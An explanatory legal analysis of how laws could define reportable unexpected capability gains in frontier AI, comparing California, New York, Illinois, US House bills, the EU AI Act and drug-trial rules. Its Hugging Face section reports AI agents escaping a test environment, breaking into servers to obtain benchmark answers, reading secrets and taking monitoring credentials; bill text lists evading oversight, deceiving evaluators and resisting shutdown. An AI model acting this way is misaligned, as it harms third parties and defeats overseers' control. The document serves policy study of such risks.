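# Legal thresholds for unexpected capability gains in AI models

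## What an unexpected capability gain is

An unexpected capability gain occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do more than someone had reason to expect. These surprises occur because developers write a general procedure for learning from data rather than specifying each ability. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, to improve the model's outputs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how developers find out what a model can do mainly by testing it after training.

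Legislators have an interest in hearing about these surprises early. The European Union, California and New York already place reporting duties on developers of the most powerful models, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way. A law could extend such duties to the discovery that a model is more capable than expected. This would be difficult because an expectation is a state of mind, and a reporting duty needs facts that a tester can measure and that a developer cannot easily arrange to avoid.

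### The basic terms

A capability is something a competent tester with good prompts and suitable equipment can get a model to do, whether or not the model usually does it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that the British government published, uses the term for performance "in specific conditions". An evaluation is a structured test with fixed tasks and a scoring rule. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. With a scaffold, a model that could otherwise only suggest code can run it, read the error message and try again.

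Elicitation can greatly affect test results. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for training the model further on the capability under test, or connecting it to the tools that help it most, with effort matched to the resources of people who might misuse it. Much testing falls short of that. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation group METR on certain multi-step tasks, where changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. On this view, a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation applies only to one test configuration. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its results, from a single scaffold and a deliberately simple protocol, as a conservative lower bound.

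Lawmakers can treat a test score only as a minimum estimate of a model's ability. If a developer tests a model weakly before release, that estimate will be low, and a stronger test a month later will show a gain even though the model has not changed.

Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count keeps changing. Laws usually define them by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to Sexton, the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU and 10<sup>26</sup> in California and New York. By June 2025, at least 30 models had crossed the EU threshold, but only a handful had crossed the state threshold.

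### Three events under one name

The phrase "unexpected capability gain" covers three events that a statute has to keep apart: an overshoot, a late discovery and an enhancement.

An overshoot occurs when a new model performs better than forecast. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own. In May 2026 it reported that this length had been doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Its tests could not reliably measure by how much, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time. They did so with only a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

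In a late discovery, a model already on the market turns out to have an ability that earlier tests missed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 2 November, according to the dates in *Bench the Weights* (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that the model could write the weights of a small neural network directly, in one reply and with no tools. Their example network had 20,486 weights and scored 517 on a version of the arcade game Breakout. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment and obtained scores of 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. Goworek and colleagues suggest that the ability may have emerged as a side effect of other improvements, because outsiders, not the developers, reported it first. The evidence for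 this is limited, because a company can know about an ability without publishing it.

An enhancement is something added to a released model, such as an update, a tool or a new scaffold. In the 72 runs of *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolds for weaker ones, and the scaffolds produced "large and reliable gains". The stronger model did the structural reasoning once and built it into the scaffold, leaving the weaker model to do the rest. The gains were smaller where the weaker model started with fewer correctable errors. Customers can make enhancements like this without telling the developer, who may have no reason to check. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that companies mostly reassess a model after a training event, such as a finished round of further training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments can extend the model's capabilities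 unnoticed.

The distinction matters legally because the records fail in a different way in each event. An overshoot proves a forecast wrong, and the new model's first test results give the event an obvious date. A late discovery shows that the test record was incomplete from the start, and the discovery may be made by someone outside the company. An enhancement makes the test record out of date, though it may have been sound at release.

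The boundary between late discovery and enhancement is blurry. Some time after the first large language models appeared, users found that asking a model to think step by step made it much better at mathematics. This could count as discovering an ability the model already had or as adding a new technique. If capability means what a model can do under competent prompting, then a better prompt reveals an existing capability while a new tool adds one, but drafters would have to write that distinction into the law.

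### The unexpected capabilities problem

The policy concern took shape with *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that frontier models pose three problems for regulators. The first, which it called the unexpected capabilities problem, is that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", both during development and after release. The other two are that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models spread quickly through copying, theft or open release.

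Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for it, which correspond closely to the three events. First, a model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data and make the model larger, but particular abilities have seemed to appear abruptly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Second, a general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a company must let a million people use a model before it discovers some of what the model can do. Third, users improve models after release by training them on specialised data, connecting them to search engines and calculators, or using one model to find prompts that work better on another.

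From this they concluded that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would miss a lot, because a hidden ability is available to every user of the model, not only the regulated ones. Spread makes this worse, because thousands of people may have downloaded a model before a regulator learns that access to it should have been restricted. They recommended testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and a fresh risk assessment whenever "significant information on model capabilities" emerges. A legal trigger has to define "significant" by a number or a procedure.

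The abilities known to have appeared abruptly by 2023 were harmless ones, such as unscrambling words, so it was an inference that dangerous ones, such as designing weapons, could appear the same way. Researchers also dispute whether the abrupt jumps are real or come from all-or-nothing scoring. Only the first strand depends on that dispute. CSET makes two points that would hold even if every capability improved smoothly: evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and nobody can predict a capability that they did not think to measure.

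### Unexpected, emergent and dangerous

Anderljung and colleagues were worried about capabilities that are both surprising and harmful. Much later writing conflates surprise and harm with a third idea, emergence, but a statute must distinguish all three.

In the standard definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. CSET notes that in the older sense, from the study of complex systems, everything a neural network can do is emergent, so that sense can't distinguish some abilities from others. "Dangerous" refers to what people or the model could do with an ability, and "unexpected" refers to what somebody believed beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities as ones that "arise unexpectedly", so a drafter who borrowed that definition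 would make a seemingly technical term depend on what somebody believed.

Each property can occur without the other two. Three-digit addition was a standard example of an emergent ability, but it is harmless, and anyone who has seen the published curves expects the next large model to manage it. A model that exactly matched UK AISI's trend line for cyber tasks would be dangerous but expected, and its ability would have grown gradually. Writing a Breakout network by hand surprised people but was not plainly dangerous. It may not be emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense either, because Goworek and colleagues suspect that it came from further training of an existing base model rather than from a new one. They point out that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra produce identical token counts on twelve sample texts, which usually indicates a shared base, though they say this is not proof.

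If "unexpected" is about belief, a statute that uses the word has to specify whose belief counts. Anderljung and colleagues quote a researcher who observed that progress on AI tests had been faster than forecasters predicted, that the forecasters had predicted faster progress than he had, and that he had probably expected faster progress than the typical specialist. The same result therefore surprised some groups more than others. In a reporting rule, the obvious candidates are the developer, the regulator and a hypothetical competent expert. The developer knows the most, but it also has the strongest reason to claim afterward that it expected the result.

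Because of that temptation, the law must also specify a record of what was expected. A memory of having expected something is weak evidence once the result is known. The record could be the results of tests before release, the developer's written predictions, or forecasts calculated from a scaling law, which is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

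The record also needs a date, because expectations quickly become outdated. *Bench the Weights* tested 19 models on 42 problems that involved directly editing the weights of neural networks. No model from before September 2026 solved more than one. GPT-6 Astra solved 29%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, solved 73%. Both results are startling compared with what August's models could do, but an expert who had read the MIT report two weeks earlier would have found the second much less startling. The August comparison is a reconstruction, since the benchmark did not appear until November.

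### Writing ignorance into a definition

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, considers a more direct way to regulate unknown models, which is to include an “epistemic element” in the legal definition. The other possible elements are measured capabilities, risk, the setting in which people use the model, and technical inputs such as computing power. An epistemic element separates known models, which people understand well and which pose familiar risks, from unknown models, whose risks may be unfamiliar and hard to predict. American chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from a government list as new.

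This definition is attractive because nobody has to amend a number to keep it current. A model counts as "frontier" until regulators understand it. The Institute concedes, however, that such a definition "might be difficult to operationalize". A regulator would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a legal power to classify models by a set procedure.

The computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was in part a proxy of this sort. When American drafters chose it, the most capable models had used about half that amount or less, so nobody had experience with models above it. Computing is useful as a legal measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can verify it. Capabilities are much harder to measure accurately, and generally nobody can measure them until training is over. But a count of operations doesn't show how a model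 changes after it crosses the threshold.

An epistemic element like the Institute's also allows a model to move only from unknown to known. GPT-6 Astra moved the other way when, after two months of use, it turned out to have an ability that the public had not heard of. A duty to report unexpected gains would cover such cases. It would also be easier to apply than an epistemic definition, because a tester can check whether one result exceeds one written record, provided the law supplies the missing details, but it is nearly impossible to determine whether anyone "understands" a model.

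### The parts of a workable trigger

A trigger is the set of facts that starts a legal duty. A trigger for unexpected capability gains needs six parts, and the Breakout case shows why each must be explicit.

- The baseline is the record of what was expected. If a developer's test report contains nothing about writing network weights, the law has to settle whether silence counts as a prediction of zero, as no prediction, or as a gap that the developer should have filled.
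- The measurement rule fixes the test, the elicitation and the scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 can also write working networks, but in 5 of 9 runs it spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and never produced any weights. A tester with a stingier allowance might have recorded no capability at all.
- The margin is how far a result must exceed the baseline before the law treats it as unexpected. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 307 and 550 came from the same model on the same task, so a margin narrower than that spread would catch noise.
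- The treatment of updates determines when a changed model gets a new baseline and when it keeps the old one. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by eleven weeks. If each release resets the record, a developer can climb a long way in small steps without ever exceeding it.
- The knowledge standard settles what the developer must know before the duty applies. It could require a confirmed internal result, or it could extend to what a careful company would have learned from a public post by researchers at MIT.
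- The deadline sets how long the developer has to report, and from which moment. Goworek and colleagues needed a three-day sprint to replicate and extend the main findings, whereas a finding about biological weapons could take far longer to confirm.

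## What current AI laws and bills make reportable

Three American state laws, two bills in the US House of Representatives and the EU AI Act contain most of the existing wording on what AI developers must report. None of them requires developers to report something because it was unexpected. Most require a report only after people have suffered harm, a model has misbehaved or an intruder has accessed a model's weights. One of the bills lists capabilities but sets no baseline, so a developer would report an expected dangerous capability on the same terms as an unexpected one.

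### The state laws

California wrote the template. Its SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), received the governor's approval on 29 September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it recognises four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
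- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work with the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder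 or theft.

A new capability is not among the four incidents. In its findings, the statement of reasons at the head of the act, the legislature explains that prompt incident reports will help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models". Findings can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but they create no duties. If a released model turned out to be able to give expert help with a biological weapon, there would be no critical safety incident until someone used that help to cause mass harm.

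The public and the state also receive information about capabilities, but at set times. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. A developer that found a dangerous ability a week after release would have no immediate duty to tell anyone unless its own framework committed it to do so, because it would have deployed nothing new and the quarterly summaries cover only internal use.

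New York and Illinois have followed California, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act, SB 315, as closely tracking the definitions in SB 53 and in New York's RAISE Act as amended. All three laws therefore probably share the gap for capabilities, but their definitions may differ in single words, and a single condition such as bodily injury can decide whether a developer has to report. Illinois also requires an independent audit. Its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of the duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers will report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, as the Illinois Senate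 GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains.

### The two House bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, covers the same four incidents as California's law but would make access to a model's weights and loss of control reportable even if no one was injured. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and kept them on a hard drive, the bill would require a report, but California's law would not because the theft caused no bodily injury. The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a model that ignores one instruction has escaped control or only malfunctioned.

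The FRONTIER Act also keeps California's timetable for published frameworks, transparency reports and quarterly summaries. It would add licensed outside assessors for the very largest developers, and the assessors would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. An assessor might well notice that a model had become more capable than its developer had documented, but the discovery would still not be a critical safety incident.

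Representative Moran's bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, dates from June and starts from a different list. Its term is "reportable activity", which covers:

- behaviour in which a model appears to be trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems
- theft of model weights, attempted theft with a credible chance of success, or signs that a model is trying to copy weights out by itself
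- "Capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model can speed up or automate AI research
- capabilities that could help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- near misses, in which luck or an outsider rather than the developer's safeguards prevented serious danger
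- any other capability, incident or combination of circumstances that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation.

The weapons and cyber capabilities must be of a scale, speed or sophistication that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The bill does not require anyone to have used them.

### The EU's serious incident

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the EU's equivalent of frontier models, to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for such models. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect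 fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A capability gain that has not led to any of these consequences does not meet the definition.

There is little guidance on how the definition applies to frontier models. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance in September 2025, but it covers a separate duty in Article 73 for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and expressly excludes the duty of model providers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observed that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry had widely criticised them for this. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting form for model providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, but a form helps only companies that have already decided to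 report.

Reporting has been inconsistent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI filed the report after its agents took over the wiki, a breakout that outside researchers found but the monitoring in place missed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If companies and regulators cannot agree on when a visible security breach is serious, they will find it harder to agree about an ability that has had no visible effect.

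### Four kinds of trigger

These events fall into four kinds. A harm trigger depends on real-world damage, a behaviour trigger on what a model did, a security trigger on access to its weights, and a capability trigger on what it could do.

| Text | Status | Harm | Behaviour | Security | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Loss of control with injury; deceiving the developer | Access to weights, with injury | None |
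| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law | Close to California | Close to California | Close to California | Close to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Close to California | Close to California | Close to California | Close to California |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Loss of control; deceiving the developer | Access to weights | None |
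| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill, June 2026 | Near misses only | Evading oversight, deceiving evaluators, resisting shutdown, gaining unauthorised access | Theft or credible attempted theft of weights; a model copying weights out | Cyber operations, AI research, weapons |
| EU AI Act | Law; AI Office enforcement since August 2026 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | None | None | None |

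Only the AI Incident Reporting Act has a real entry in the last column. Its entry in the harm column has an odd gap, because the Act covers harm that nearly happened but has no category for harm that did happen. Its near-miss provision refers to the "incident or harm" described in the earlier categories, but those categories describe behaviour, theft and capabilities.

These laws and bills address surprise only through an exception. SB 53 and both House bills exclude some misbehaviour that appears in a test designed to elicit it. Testers who build such a test think the behaviour might appear, so the exception roughly separates what the developer was looking for from what it was not. The same exception would work badly for capabilities. Developers find capabilities mainly by testing for them, so it would exempt nearly every discovery, including the alarming ones. The AI Incident Reporting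 Act sensibly applies the exception only to its behaviour category.

The table also shows how the three kinds of unexpected gain would be treated. An overshoot in cyber ability would be reportable only under the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would equally cover a model exactly on UK AISI's trend line. A late discovery, such as GPT-6 Astra's ability to write the weights of a game-playing network, would not be reportable under any of the laws or bills, since it injured no one and, at that scale, is unlikely to count as accelerating advanced AI research. A customer's enhancement of a model would be reportable only if the result fell under one of the listed capabilities and the developer learned of it.

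### Can a capability be an activity that has occurred?

The AI Incident Reporting Act is the best existing example of a capability trigger, and its wording shows how hard such triggers are to draft. A developer must report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity "has occurred" in relation to a covered model. This wording works for events such as a theft or an escape attempt, but a capability is a standing property of a model and does not "occur".

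A court would have to decide which event triggers the duty to report. If it treated merely having a capability as the reportable activity, the developer would owe a report as soon as it knew the model had the capability, regardless of when the capability arose. This reading fits the text fairly well, since the cyber and weapons categories begin with the word "capabilities" and don't mention a demonstration. It would also make almost every covered model reportable on its first day. The bill covers only models that the Secretary of Commerce designates, and in setting the thresholds for designation the Secretary must "give particular weight" to whether a model is capable of reportable activity. The government would therefore designate models largely for their dangerous capabilities and then receive reports of those same capabilities.

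The activity could instead be a display of the ability, in a test or in use. The category on AI research supports this interpretation because it refers to evidence that a model "has demonstrated the ability". But courts usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in neighbouring provisions, so the use of "demonstrated" in one category counts against reading it into the others. This interpretation also gives no way to count activities. A model that finds software flaws for customers all day displays the ability thousands of times, too many to report individually.

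It is most useful to treat the developer's discovery of the ability as the event, and the bill gives this reading some support. Each report must include the date or period in which the developer "discovered the relevant information" and describe the "incident, behavior, or capability" concerned. But the main provision treats knowledge and activity as separate, since the developer must know that something has occurred. If what occurred is the developer's own discovery, the provision is circular.

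Whichever interpretation a court chose, a developer would probably not have to report a model again and again for an ability it always had, because the duty is to submit a report after acquiring knowledge, and one report discharges it. But a later gain in the same ability might go unreported. Suppose a developer reports in January that its model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, then discovers in June that the model does this ten times faster with a better scaffold. The June discovery is the unexpected gain. The bill requires supplemental reports when "additional material information" about the reportable activity becomes available, and a generous reading could include the June result. But the developer's lawyer could answer that the company had already reported a capability for cyber operations in January. Without a baseline, the text provides no way to determine how much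 of the June result the January report already covered.

The cyber and weapons categories compare a model with the outside world rather than with its developer's expectations. The weapons category concerns "uplift", meaning help to people who would otherwise lack such capabilities. The FRONTIER Act similarly limits its weapons provision to assistance "that is not publicly available", and SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source other than an AI model. These comparisons measure how much difference a model makes to a would-be attacker, which doesn't depend on whether the developer expected it. A developer may fully predict an enormous difference, or be surprised by a capability that adds nothing to what a library offers.

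A law could reasonably use a fixed list of reportable capabilities instead of an expectation baseline. A regulator wants to know about a model that can help build a weapon whether or not the developer expected it, and a developer cannot avoid reporting a listed capability by predicting huge gains in advance. Such a list is probably the better starting point for a government that knows little about frontier models. But once most covered models have the listed capabilities, every developer files much the same report, and the regulator cannot tell from the fact of a report whether anything has changed. UK AISI's cyber tests are already close to this point, since two models completed the longest tasks almost every time.

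The AI research category is also unclear, because of the words "when unprompted". It covers a model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, where the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious. "Unprompted" cannot sensibly mean without any prompt, because a language model produces nothing until it receives some input. It might mean that the model began doing AI research without being asked. The category would then cover a strange and worrying behaviour but miss the ordinary route to automated research, in which a company instructs its models to do the work. Or it might mean without special prompting, so that only abilities that appear with little effort count. That would reverse the usual meaning of capability, which is what competent prompting can bring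 out, and it would reward a company for testing its models lazily. The category's apparent purpose is to warn the government that AI development may be about to speed up, and deleting "when unprompted" would serve that purpose better than any of these readings.

### Risks that nobody could foresee

A less obvious problem is that the FRONTIER Act, like California's law, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". In law, "foreseeable" usually refers to what a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated, whether or not the developer did. This standard suits duties to prepare, because a company cannot plan for something nobody could have imagined. But the drafters also used the definition to decide which events a company must report, even though reports are most informative when they cover events nobody imagined.

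A model built for materials science might turn out to give expert-level help with a chemical weapon, through a route that no expert had considered, and mass casualties might follow. Harm is reportable if it results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable risk. A court could hold that everyone can foresee frontier models helping with chemical weapons, since the act itself names that danger, and the developer would then have to report. But on that reading the word "foreseeable" excludes almost nothing, and courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that gives one of its words no effect. A court might instead require that this ability was foreseeable in this kind of model. The harm would then not come from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, and the duty to report would be weakest for the most unexpected capabilities.

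This matters less after an event that kills fifty people, because the developer would almost certainly report it whatever its lawyers thought of the definition, and the news would be public anyway. It matters more for the deception incident, which only the developer's own staff may know about. That incident requires a model's deception of its developer to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", so the same word applies. It also applies to the quarterly summaries, which concern catastrophic risk too. The FRONTIER Act's incidents for access to weights and loss of control avoid the problem because neither mentions catastrophic risk. SB 53's versions of those two incidents also avoid it, but they require injury. New York and Illinois probably use the same phrase, if their definitions follow California's as closely as Davis Wright Tremaine reports.

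Once a developer discovers a hidden ability, the danger from it becomes foreseeable and can from then on be a catastrophic risk. But a catastrophic risk is not in itself a critical safety incident under either text, so the discovery triggers no report of its own. It only changes what the developer must consider in its next assessment.

EU law has similar wording but also covers effects that have already happened, even if nobody could have predicted them. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, describes systemic risks as including "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" of certain kinds. American drafters could add the word "actual" without changing anything else in their definitions. This would cover unforeseeable harm that has already occurred, but it would not help with an unexpected ability that has not yet caused any.

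### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested these definitions. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that two models took part, and that OpenAI said the one chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. The models broke in to obtain the solutions to a benchmark, according to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

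*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and after an alert on 27 June the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

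OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether EU law required it to. The argument that it did not starts with the Act's definitions, which Zhang Ying explains in a Chinese-language analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the Act's duties, including incident reporting, apply to models on the market, and OpenAI's research model was not on the market. Küsters adds that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law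 firm William Fry, who called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service.

An unnamed Commission official defended a wider interpretation in the same coverage. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Eliška Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

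The main question is whether the law applies to a model because of its commercial status or because of its effects. For the research model, the Act's wording favours the sceptics, since a break-in is hard to describe as making a product available to customers. But the Commission has the stronger case on the Act's purpose, because the Act would protect Europeans poorly if it did not cover the most capable models until their release. The second model might also matter. If OpenAI had already put it on the EU market, the duty could apply through that model, but then the outcome would depend on which models a company happened to include in a test. Even if the Act applied, someone would still have to decide whether access to servers and private code amounts to serious harm to property or to any of the other listed results.

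The AI Office has meanwhile sent OpenAI a formal request for information, after judging the documents the company had volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It sent Anthropic a request too, after one of that company's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The answer also matters for unexpected capability gains, which normally show up in a new model's first tests, before release. A European rule on capability gains that relied on the same definitions would begin to apply only after those tests, and so would miss the most informative stage.

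California's SB 53 covers a developer from the start of a frontier model's training, and incident reports must state whether the incident arose from internal use, so it would not matter that OpenAI had never released the model. But no deaths or bodily injuries appear in the published accounts, and the damage did not approach a billion dollars. The remaining possible ground for a report is deception by the model. The law excepts behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but OpenAI's test targeted hacking, so the exception probably does not cover the agents' conduct toward OpenAI itself. The agents also obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, but stealing credentials is not necessarily deception, and the state would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's law therefore probably did not require a report, and laws in New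 York and Illinois that follow its definitions closely would probably give the same result.

The FRONTIER Act would very likely have required a report, because loss of control is reportable under the bill even if no one is injured. OpenAI might have argued that a research model falls outside the bill, which covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". That argument looks weak because the model had been operating on another company's servers and the bill expressly provides for reports about internal use.

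The AI Incident Reporting Act would have applied earliest. Its behaviour category includes getting around safeguards and obtaining unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour only if the behaviour appeared solely because a test was designed to elicit it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment. The behaviour OpenAI's team saw in late May would probably have met the definition, and a report would then have been due in early June, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the bill applies only to models that the Secretary of Commerce has designated, so it would cover an internal research model only if the Secretary designated models by general thresholds rather than by name.

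## How medicine, nuclear power and chemicals law define the unexpected

No AI law or bill yet sets a baseline for what counts as expected, but regulators in older fields have had to write one. Most of them compare an event with a document filed beforehand. An event the document does not cover is legally unexpected, even if someone privately expected it.

### Drug trials

In the United States, the company or institution responsible for a trial of an unapproved drug, called the sponsor, generally has to file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sponsor also writes an investigator brochure for the investigators, the doctors who give the drug to patients. The brochure describes the drug, its effects in animals and people, and its possible risks.

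The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reporting* defines an adverse event as unexpected if the investigator brochure does not list it, or does not list it "at the specificity or severity that has been observed". For example, if the brochure mentions only hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. If the brochure mentions only strokes, a stroke caused by a travelling blood clot is unexpected because it is more specific. Where a trial has no brochure, an event is unexpected if it is inconsistent with the risk information in the sponsor's application.

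FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements* (2010), the notice that introduced the current wording, explains that an event can be unexpected even if the brochure predicts it from the drug's pharmacology or from experience with similar drugs. The event stays unexpected until someone has observed it with the drug itself and the sponsor has updated the brochure.

A sponsor must report an event only if it is serious, unexpected and suspected to be caused by the drug. Serious events include death, hospital admission, lasting incapacity and birth defects. Suspicion requires some evidence of a causal link. A single case is enough for a rare condition that doctors strongly associate with drugs, such as severe liver injury. If the event is common among the patients being treated even without the drug, the sponsor needs an analysis showing that it is more frequent among those taking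 the drug.

The sponsor must report within 15 calendar days of determining that an event qualifies. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has 7 calendar days from first receiving the information. The FDA says that for a serious and unexpected reaction in a trial, the 15 days start when the sponsor receives the investigator's information, so the sponsor can't extend the deadline by delaying its determination.

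The sponsor therefore writes the baseline and generally also decides whether an event exceeds it. It has less control over whether an event counts as serious, because either the sponsor's or the investigator's judgment is enough.

Two other duties in the same rule are close to what a law on capability gains would need. A sponsor must report any "clinically important increase" in the rate of a serious suspected reaction above the rate in the brochure or trial protocol, even if the reaction itself is already listed. The AI Incident Reporting Act has no such provision for later gains in an ability that a developer has already reported. Sponsors must also report animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people, even if someone else ran the tests and no patient has been harmed. California's SB 53 does not require an incident report for a comparable laboratory finding about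 what a model can do.

### Medical devices

The rules for experimental medical devices give the regulator more control over the baseline. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* defines an "unanticipated adverse device effect" as a serious effect, life-threatening problem or death associated with a device, if the investigational plan or application did not identify it "in nature, severity, or degree of incidence", which makes frequency part of the definition.

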